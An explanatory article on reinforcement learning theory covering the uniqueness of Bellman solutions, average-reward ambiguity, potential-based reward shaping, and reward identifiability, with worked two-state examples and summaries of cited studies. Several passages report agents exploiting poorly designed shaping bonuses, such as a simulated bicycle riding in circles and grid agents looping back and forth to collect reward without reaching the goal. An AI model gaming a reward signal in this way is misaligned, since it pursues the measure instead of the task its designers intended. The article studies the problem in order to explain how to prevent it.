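# The uniqueness and ambiguity of value functions in reinforcement learning

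## Rewards, value functions and the conditions for a unique solution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Engineers use reinforcement learning for game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the later stages of training language models. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, not just the next reward, so most algorithms estimate a value function, which assigns to each state the total reward the agent can expect to collect from then on.

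A state's value can differ from the immediate reward for leaving it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, illustrates this with an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid. Any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the move puts the agent near the edge of the grid, and each bump into the edge gives a reward of −1. Another special square gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because the agent lands in a better place.

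An agent's aims are difficult to read off its value function because one task can have many value functions, depending on how the task is formulated. The same chapter formulates pole-balancing, where a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, in two ways. One version gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up. The other gives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. If the pole falls after ten steps, the first version gives a total of 10 and the second (with a discount of 0.9, and ignoring later falls) about −0.39. The best policy in both is to keep the pole up, so the values are definite within each formulation but differ greatly between the two.

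### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states; a set of actions; the dynamics P(s′|s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function R(s,a,s′); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

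A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away contributes about a third of its size to the return. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds M in size, the return cannot exceed M/(1 − γ), so it stays finite even over infinitely many steps.

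Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the usual definitions in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π. Both functions depend on the reward only through its average over next states, r(s,a).

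The advantage is the difference between the action value and the state value, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better or worse it is to take action a in state s and then follow the policy π than to follow π from the start.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. V\*, Q\* and A\* denote the V, Q and A functions of an optimal policy. There may be many optimal policies, but they all share the same V\*, Q\* and A\*, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

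Values in neighbouring states constrain one another, because a return is just the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

Replacing the average over actions with the best action gives the Bellman optimality equation:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) ]

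The expression inside the brackets of the second equation is Q\*(s,a). An agent that knows Q\* can therefore act optimally, with no further planning, by choosing the action with the largest Q\* value in each state.

### A two-state example

In a simple example, an MDP has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying gives a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B. Going gives a reward of 0 and leads to the other state. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

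Suppose first that the agent always stays. The Bellman equation for A is V(A) = 1 + 0.9·V(A), so V(A) = 10. For B, it is V(B) = 2 + 0.9·V(B), so V(B) = 20. The agent can do better in A by going to B and staying there, which yields 0 + 0.9·20 = 18. The action "go" in A therefore has an advantage of +8 under the always-stay policy. Leaving B for A would yield only 0.9·10 = 9, so the agent should stay in B.

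The improved policy, go in A and stay in B, has V(A) = 18 and V(B) = 20. We can check that no better policy exists by substituting these values into the optimality equation. In A, staying gives 1 + 0.9·18 = 17.2 and going gives 18. In B, staying gives 20 and going gives 0.9·18 = 16.2. The larger number in each state equals the policy's value there, so V\*(A) = 18 and V\*(B) = 20.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q\* | Advantage |
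|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 17.2 | −0.8 |
| A | go | 0 | B | 18 | 0 |
| B | stay | 2 | B | 20 | 0 |
| B | go | 0 | A | 16.2 | −3.8 |

An agent that stays in A for one more step gains 1 now but reaches B a step later, so it loses a reward of 2 one step from now. The advantage of staying is therefore 1 − 0.9·2 = −0.8. An agent that leaves B needs two steps to leave and return, so it loses two rewards of 2, and the advantage of leaving is −(2 + 0.9·2) = −3.8. At an optimum, no action has a positive advantage, and every action an optimal policy uses has an advantage of zero.

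### Why a discount below 1 leaves only one solution

Each V^π(s) is an expectation, so it is a single number once the return is well defined. The Bellman equation may still have solutions other than V^π. Algorithms generally search for a function that satisfies the equation, so if other solutions exist, an algorithm may find one of them instead.

With γ below 1 and finitely many states, the optimal value function is the only solution to the optimality equation. Let T be the operation that takes any guess v about the values and returns the right-hand side of the equation. A solution is a guess that T leaves unchanged. Let d be the largest gap between two guesses, v and w, in any state.

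1. Fix a state and an action. The reward r(s,a) is the same for both guesses and cancels. What remains is γ times an average of the gaps in the next states, which is at most γd.
2. Take the best action for each guess. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γd entry by entry, their maxima also differ by at most γd. So after T, the largest gap is at most γd.
3. Suppose v and w are both solutions. T changes neither, so the gap is still d, and therefore d ≤ γd. Since γ < 1, this forces d = 0, and v and w are the same function.

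Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction. The same steps work for the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, with an average over actions in place of the maximum. Because T is a contraction, a solution also exists, and applying T repeatedly to any initial guess converges to it. This method is called value iteration, and Chen and colleagues show that each step shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

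In the two-state example, if both values start at zero, the successive estimates for (A, B) are (1, 2), (1.9, 3.8), (3.42, 5.42) and (4.878, 6.878). The largest error starts at 20 and shrinks by a tenth each round, to 18, 16.2, 14.58 and 13.122, so it takes 73 rounds to get within 0.01 of the true values. The best action in A stops changing much sooner. Staying is better with one or two steps left (1.9 against 1.8 with two), but going to B is better with three steps left (3.42 against 2.71) and at every longer horizon.

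The argument assumes that the largest gap d is finite. This is always true with finitely many states, but with infinitely many states one has to restrict attention to bounded functions, or the solution may not be unique. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) gives the example of a process that moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and so on forever, where the reward is always 0. The true value is 0 everywhere, but v(x) = c/γˣ also satisfies the Bellman equation for any constant c, because each state's value is exactly γ times that of the next. When c is not 0, these solutions grow without limit, so requiring boundedness rules them out. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, need the same restriction for value functions defined on whole histories, of which there are infinitely many.

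### What fails without discounting

When γ = 1, step 3 gives only d ≤ d, which holds for any d. The smallest example of this failure has one state, one action that returns to it, and a reward of 0. Its Bellman equation is v = v, which every real number solves, as *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) notes. The actual return in this loop is 0, so the value function is well defined, but the equation does not determine it. If the reward is 1 instead, the equation becomes v = 1 + v, which has no solution, and the return is infinite. State B of the running example has this second problem.

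For tasks that end, one way to remove the ambiguity is to use a classical theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, as *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) does. The theorem concerns undiscounted problems with a goal state that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward. The Bellman equation at the goal reduces to v = v, which any number satisfies, so one has to set the goal's value to 0 by hand. Otherwise, if a state is one step from the goal and that step has a reward of −1, the state's value is −1 plus whatever number one chose for the goal.

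Even when the goal's value is fixed, zero-reward loops elsewhere can allow more than one solution. Suppose that in the state before the goal the agent may also wait with a reward of 0. The equation is then v = max(−1, v), and every number from −1 upwards satisfies it. If each step of waiting instead has a reward of −0.1, the only solution is v = −1. The theorem excludes zero-reward waiting by requiring that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that any deterministic policy that fails to do so has a value of minus infinity in at least one state. The optimal value function is then the only solution that gives the goal a value of 0.

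*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies agents whose goals are given as logical formulas about sequences of events. It finds that when the Bellman equation has several solutions, a learning algorithm may fail to converge or may converge to a wrong one. The remedy is to set the value to 0 throughout any region that the agent cannot leave and in which it can never satisfy the formula.

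For tasks that go on forever, the usual alternative to discounting is the average reward per step. In the running example the best achievable average is 2, since the agent can move to B and stay. Values then measure how far a state puts the agent ahead of or behind that average. Writing ρ for the best average and h for these relative values, the equation is

ρ + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) ]

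With ρ = 2, the equation for A reduces to h(A) = h(B) − 2, and the one for B holds automatically. So (h(A), h(B)) could be (−2, 0), (98, 100) or any other pair in which h(B) is larger by 2. The equations still hold when a constant is added to h, because it is added to both sides. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) states the general result that, for a fixed policy under which the agent keeps returning to every state, the average reward is unique and the relative values are unique up to an added constant. The usual convention selects one solution by requiring h to average to zero over the states the policy visits in the long run. In the example, the agent ends up in B permanently, so h(B) = 0 and h(A) = −2.

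The constant does not affect the choice of actions. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) observes that only relative values determine the policy, and that most average-reward algorithms converge to the values plus an offset that depends on where the algorithm started or on a reference state.

Sometimes, though, even the relative values are not unique. If staying in B in the running example paid 1, the same as staying in A, the best average would be 1, and the equations would require only that h(A) and h(B) differ by no more than 1. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) work through this two-state case in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. In the broad class of problems they study, the extra freedom appears when there are separate regions where an agent could stay forever and still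 act optimally, but repeatedly travelling between them would lower the average. They consider this common in practice. With a discount of 0.9, the two-state example has a unique solution, in which both states have a value of 10.

### What has to be fixed, and three questions about changing it

The values 18 and 20 depend on the rewards, the dynamics, the discount and the decision to describe the situation as two states. Given all four, V\* is unique. Changing only the discount changes the values and can also change the optimal policy. At γ = 0.99 the optimal policy is the same as before, but the values are 198 and 200. At γ = 0.5 the values are 2 and 4, and staying and going are equally good in A, so there are infinitely many optimal policies, all with the same V\*. Below 0.5, an agent in A should stay there forever. If the rewards are known and the agent acts optimally, an observer who sees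 it move from A to B and remain there can infer only that γ is at least 0.5, which is not enough to determine the values.

The most studied question that follows from this is which rewards give the same behaviour. Adding 1 to every reward in the example raises V\* to 28 and 30, because an extra 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in every state. Doubling every reward instead raises V\* to 36 and 40. Neither change alters the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, a state-dependent way of adding rewards. Skalse and colleagues generalise the question by asking, for any object that can be computed from a reward function, which other reward functions yield the same object. Whether two rewards give the same behaviour also depends on how the agent chooses actions. Adding the constant leaves every advantage unchanged, while doubling the rewards changes the advantage of −0.8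 to −1.6. The doubling doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best action, but it does affect one that makes mistakes more often when they lose less value.

Values also depend on how states are described, even when the world and the rewards don't change. If the description includes the colour of a lamp that affects nothing, A splits into two states worth 18 each, which is harmless. If the description omits the difference between A and B, one number must represent both A's value of 18 and B's value of 20, and the right number depends on how often the agent is in each state. The best action also depends on whether the agent is in A or B.

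Finally, an agent that plans needs a model, its own estimate of the dynamics and rewards, and different models can give the same values. Suppose that in a faulty model of the example, "go" in B succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B. The estimated value of going from B rises from 16.2 to 17.1, which is still below 20, so V\* is again 18 and 20 and the optimal policy is unchanged. But for the policy that stays in A and goes in B, the value of B is about 8.2 in the faulty model instead of the true 9. Whether two models count as equivalent therefore depends on which policies one evaluates with them.

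## Potential shaping: adding rewards without changing the best policy

If the only reward in a reinforcement learning task comes at a distant goal, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers often add rewards for partial progress, known as shaping rewards, to give earlier feedback. However, the agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of completing the task.

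Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

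Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a short chain of states without discounting. Each step along the chain yields a reward of −1, the final step into the goal yields 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward then yields 2 and a step back still yields −1, so an agent gains 1 per round trip by moving back and forth. If it does this forever, its total reward eventually exceeds the 100 from reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then yields −2, as it did without the bonus.

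### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward of each transition from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a continuing discounted task, the shaped version has the same optimal policies as the original for any bounded function Φ and any dynamics. In Klassen's chain, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

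To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and the later intermediate terms, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. With γ below 1 and Φ bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total therefore approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions.

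Taking expectations gives, for every policy π,

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q′^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s)

where the prime marks the shaped task. Subtracting one equation from the other removes Φ, so every advantage stays the same. This is stronger than the theorem's claim about optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.8 short of the optimum still falls exactly 0.8 short, and an agent that makes a mistake less often the more it costs will make the same mistakes at the same rates.

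The word "potential" comes from physics, where the work done against gravity on a walk depends on the heights of the endpoints and not on the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy exact. It defines a reward function as conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same starting state have the same return, and proves that the conservative reward functions are exactly the shaping terms of bounded potentials.

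### The two-state example with shaping

If Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 in the running example, with γ = 0.9 as before, the added reward is 0.9·10 − 10 = −1 for staying in A, −10 for going from A to B, and 9 for going from B to A.

| State | Action | Old reward | Shaping | New reward | New Q\* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | −1 | 0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| A | go | 0 | −10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
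| B | stay | 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| B | go | 0 | 9 | 9 | 16.2 | −3.8 |

Leaving A now brings an immediate penalty and leaving B brings a large immediate reward, but the best policy is still to go to B and stay there. V\* falls from 18 to 8 in A and remains 20 in B, and the advantages are unchanged.

An agent that starts in A loses a discounted total of 10 to shaping whatever it does, and only the timing differs. If it goes to B and stays, it loses all 10 on the first step. If it stays in A, it loses 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it alternates between the states, it loses 10 on each move to B and gains 9 on each move back. The discounted loss is 10 − 0.9·9 = 1.9 per round trip, and 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10 over endless round trips.

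Optimal behaviour doesn't even determine which state has the higher value. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 instead, V\* is 18 in A and 10 in B, and the agent still leaves A for B at the first opportunity. Since Φ can be any bounded function, so can V\* − Φ, including zero everywhere (when Φ = V\*). An observer who sees only optimal behaviour and doesn't know the reward therefore can't rule out any bounded function as the optimal value function.

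### When other additions fail

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any added reward that lacks the potential form may produce suboptimal policies. Parr (2024) states in the lecture slides *Shaping* that for every such addition, there is some MDP in which it changes the optimal policy. The same addition may be harmless in other MDPs.

The two-state example shows both outcomes. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for each move from A to B and no penalty for moving back. No potential produces this bonus, because staying put earns no bonus in either state, which requires Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0, and the bonus for moving would then also be zero. If the bonus is 5, moving back and forth forever, starting from A, is worth 5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3, while going to B and staying is worth 5 + 18 = 23. The agent therefore circulates like the bicycle. If the bonus is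 1, going to B and staying is worth 19 and remains best. But if the original task had no rewards, every policy would have been optimal, and even a bonus of 1 would make moving back and forth the only optimal policy.

That last case contains most of the reasoning behind the converse. When the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a safe addition has to leave all policies equally good. If c(s) is the return they all share from state s and moves are deterministic, then any action from s to s′ must satisfy F(s,a,s′) + γc(s′) = c(s). Rearranging gives F(s,a,s′) = c(s) − γc(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −c.

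The original proof requires the added reward to be safe under all possible dynamics. Jenner and colleagues suppose instead that the designer knows certain transitions to be impossible, such as moves through the walls of a maze, and they require safety only in the MDPs that respect those limits, under every possible original reward. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition, provided that the agent might have control over where it goes, meaning that if a state can lead to two different next states, there must be two different actions that could lead to them. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, if each state offers only one action, there is only one policy and every added reward is safe.

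*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns that the converse does not mean all useful shaping must have the potential form. A designer who knows the environment's dynamics can change the rewards in many other ways without changing the best policy.

### Scaling and constant shifts

Ng and colleagues list one other safe change, which is to multiply every reward by a positive number and add a constant. This is the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory. Multiplying every reward by k multiplies every return by k, so the ranking of policies stays the same if k is positive. If k is zero, all policies become equally good, and if k is negative, their ranking reverses.

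In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state:

Φ = −c/(1 − γ)

The shaping term is then γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c. For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, Φ is −10, which is why adding 1 to every reward raised both values in the running example by 10.

When episodes can end, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. Suppose an agent can finish now for a reward of 1 or wait and receive 0 at each step, again with γ = 0.9. Finishing is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0. Adding 1 to every reward makes finishing worth 2 and waiting forever worth 10, so waiting becomes the better choice. A negative constant favors shorter episodes instead. If 2 is subtracted from the pole-balancing task's reward of +1 per step, each step gives a reward of −1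 and the best policy is to drop the pole immediately.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work on constant shifts overlooked this problem, and that it can be corrected by requiring the potential to be 0 in the state where the episode ends. For c = 1, the finishing step then receives 0 − (−10) = 10 instead of 1, which equals the total value of the constants the agent gives up by stopping. Finishing is now worth 11 and waiting 10, which restores the original difference of 1.

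### The condition on terminal states

The same rule applies to all potentials. In the proof, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanished because the trajectory went on forever. If an episode ends after N steps, the agent keeps γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on its actions because they determine where and when the episode ends.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the potentials are 1000 in the first, 10 in the second and 0 in the state before them, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent then wrongly prefers the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which is true of nearly every discount factor used in practice.

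An earlier suggestion was to give no shaping reward on the last transition. Grześ explains that this fails because a designer can create the same bias with the potentials of the states just before the end. Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 for whatever state a trajectory stops in does work, and this includes a state where a time limit cuts the trajectory off. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it. To see why zero is right, suppose the agent stayed in the final state forever. Shaping would subtract (1 − γ)Φ(s_N) on every further step, and the discounted sum of these subtractions would exactly cancel what Φ(s_N) had added to the return. Ending the episode removes the subtractions, so Φ(s_N) must be zero to leave nothing uncancelled.

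The leftover is easy to miss, even when deliberately checking the theorem. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's scores for an agent's progress as the potential, so that bad scores cannot change which policy is best. The paper tests this on a three-state task with γ = 0.9, in which the best policy reaches the end in two steps and is worth 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, it reports a shaped value of 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.9²·1. The last term is the leftover from the final state's potential of 1. With the final potential set to 0, the value would be −0.1. The best policy stays the same in this task, which has only one final state, but Grześ's example shows that the leftover can change the best policy in other tasks.

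### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise Φ while the agent learns, for instance as estimates of the true values improve. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if each transition uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The amount added on arrival at a state equals the amount subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel as before and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀(s₀).

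If the designer uses the old potential for both terms, the sum no longer cancels. In the running example, suppose all potentials start at 0 and Φ(B) rises to 10 while the agent makes its first move. If the agent goes to B, the correct rule adds 0.9·10 = 9 to its reward on arrival. Each later step in B subtracts 1, and these subtractions also total 9 when discounted to the start. With the old potential, the agent gets no bonus on arrival but still loses 1 per step afterwards. Going to B at once is then worth 18 − 9 = 9, less than the 10 from staying in A forever.

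The guarantee is also limited in scope. If Φ changes on a fixed schedule, the result holds for the task with time included in the state. If Φ depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, Bahrpeyma argues that the state would have to include those too, and that the result doesn't carry over to the original task. Many algorithms also store old transitions and learn from them again later, when Φ may have changed. Recalculating the potential of only the state that a stored transition leads to breaks the cancellation. Recalculating the potentials of both states restores it, but the agent then faces a new shaped task every time Φ is revised.

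### Two learners that act alike and store different numbers

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, shows that a fixed potential has the same effect as a different starting guess. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent adjusts one entry:

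Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α decides how much of it the agent corrects.

Take two learners. One receives shaping rewards and begins with a table Q₁ of zeros. The other receives no shaping, and every entry for state s in its table Q₂ begins at Φ(s). Suppose that Q₂ exceeds Q₁ by Φ(s) throughout, as it does at the start, and that both learners have the same experience. The second learner's error is

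r + γ[maxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Moving the two potentials to the front gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′,a′) − Q₁(s,a), which is the first learner's error with the shaping reward included. Both learners therefore change their entries by the same amount, so the entries still differ by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next experience.

With the potentials 10 and 0 from the worked example and α = 0.5, suppose both learners first go from A to B. The shaped learner receives −10 and lowers its entry from 0 to −5. The other learner receives 0, which makes its target 0, and lowers its entry from 10 to 5. If they then go back to A, the shaped learner receives 9, while the other receives 0 but adds the discounted value of A, 0.9·10 = 9. Both raise their entry for leaving B to 4.5. In the long run, with enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate, the shaped learner's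 values for A approach 7.2 and 8, and the other learner's approach 17.2 and 18.

The two learners also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values within a state. This is true of learners that always take the action with the highest Q-value, learners that do so but occasionally act at random, and learners that use the softmax rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. The two learners then behave identically throughout training. One ends up storing 8 as the value of A and the other 18, but nobody could tell from their behaviour which learner stores which value.

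Wiewiora extends the argument to related tabular algorithms and concludes that with discrete states, one may as well set the initial values instead of shaping the rewards. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where adjusting one estimate changes others. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails for potentials that change over time, even when the optimal policy stays the same.

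### What agents learn in practice

The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how long an agent takes to find one. Wiewiora's result is a reason to expect large differences in learning time, since starting guesses strongly affect exploration.

Müller and Kudenko analyze how potential shaping affects an agent's first updates. If all Q-values start at q, the first visit to a transition raises the action's value only when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. The same potential can therefore draw an agent toward an action or away from it, depending on q. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential, so that the best actions earned a shaped reward of 0 and all others earned less. An agent with starting values of 0 learned the task quickly. With starting values of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried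 action looks better than the ones already tried, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps choosing it.

Practical difficulties can also lead engineers to change the formula. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Potential shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary bonuses, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the added terms. They found training more stable when they left γ out of the shaping term and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. This is equivalent to adding (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every correctly shaped reward, which rewards the agent for being in states with high potential. In the running example with Φ(A)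 = 10, staying in A would then be worth 10 and going to B only −10 + 18 = 8, so the best policy would change.

The most direct test of what shaping does to learning is *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* by Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026). They trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap, either in a wall or in a line of lava that ends the episode with no reward. The layout changed every episode. The agents had no memory and saw only the seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells around them. All used the same settings of PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, for three million steps, and only the reward differed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran each condition ten times, for 160 runs in total, and preregistered their main comparisons.

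One group of agents used a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used one based on the shortest path around obstacles. A third group received a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it, as in the bicycle example. The table shows the success rate (0 to 1) averaged over training, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task in brackets.

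| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Progress bonus, no charge | 0.00 (10) | not run | 0.00 (10) | not run |

Learning failed in all 20 runs when the bonus had no offsetting deduction. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted total of about 2, while the task itself gives a return of at most 1, and the trained agents went round in loops.

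Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but on the lava task only the shortest-path potential helped. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Without shaping, the agents mostly failed because they could not find the gap, and the shortest path leads through it. On the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower than no shaping (p = 0.002).

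Shaping also made agents die more often early in training. The potentials were negative and rose to 0 at the end of an episode, as the terminal condition requires, so a step into lava halfway to the goal earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Stepping into lava is still never optimal, because a death and a success receive the same discounted total of shaping over a whole episode. But an agent that has barely begun to learn receives the 0.5 immediately. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one.

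The three failures of the shortest-path potential on the wall task are harder to explain. Those agents went in loops until time ran out. Because the potential was negative, standing still earned a small positive reward at every step, and an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential by 1 everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned. With so few runs, the failure rates are uncertain, and the cause is still unknown. One possible cause is that a shaped agent has to estimate V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position on a map it cannot see.

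## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour in a fixed environment

Potential shaping, positive scaling and some other changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. A complete list of such changes depends on what has to stay the same, which may be only the optimal policy or also how often an agent makes each mistake. This matters in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, because the observer cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour.

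### Sorting reward functions into classes

Skalse and colleagues handle all versions of the question with one definition. For any object that can be computed from a reward function in a given MDP, such as the optimal Q-function, a policy or a ranking of trajectories, two reward functions belong to the same class if they give the same object. With unlimited data about the object, an observer can find out which class contains the true reward function, but cannot narrow down the reward function any further.

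The classes also show how much ambiguity is harmless. Suppose an engineer learns a reward function from one object, f, and uses it to compute another, g. Any reward function that fits the data will do if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. In other words, each class of f must lie inside a single class of g, so the classes of f must be at least as fine. If one class of f overlaps two classes of g, the engineer may end up with the wrong g even with unlimited data.

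This condition always holds when g can be computed from f. For example, the advantages can be computed from the optimal Q-function, and the optimal actions from the advantages. Two reward functions with the same optimal Q-function therefore have the same advantages and the same optimal actions, and each step can merge classes of reward functions but not split them.

The running example has two states and two actions. If the reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, a reward function consists of 2·2·2 = 8 numbers.

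### Moving reward between possible next states

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states while keeping their average for each state and action:

Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) R₁(s,a,s′) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) R₂(s,a,s′)

Suppose an action leads to two next states with equal probability. Changing the rewards for those transitions from 4 and 4 to 0 and 8 keeps the average at 4. The reward the agent receives then depends on which state it reaches, but the expected return of every policy stays the same. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value because they don't affect the average.

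Skalse and colleagues prove that a Q-function determines the reward function up to S′-redistribution. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

Anyone who knows the Q-function, the policy and the dynamics can calculate the right-hand side. In the running example, the reward for staying in A is 17.2 − 0.9·18 = 1, and the reward for going from A to B is 18 − 0.9·20 = 0. But this calculation gives only the reward averaged over next states, not the reward for each one. All moves in this example are deterministic, so the rewards for the four possible transitions are known, while those for the four impossible ones, such as choosing to stay in A and ending up in B, are unknown.

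If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution can't change it, and the Q-function determines the reward completely. If the reward depends only on the state, the value function of a known policy is enough to determine it.

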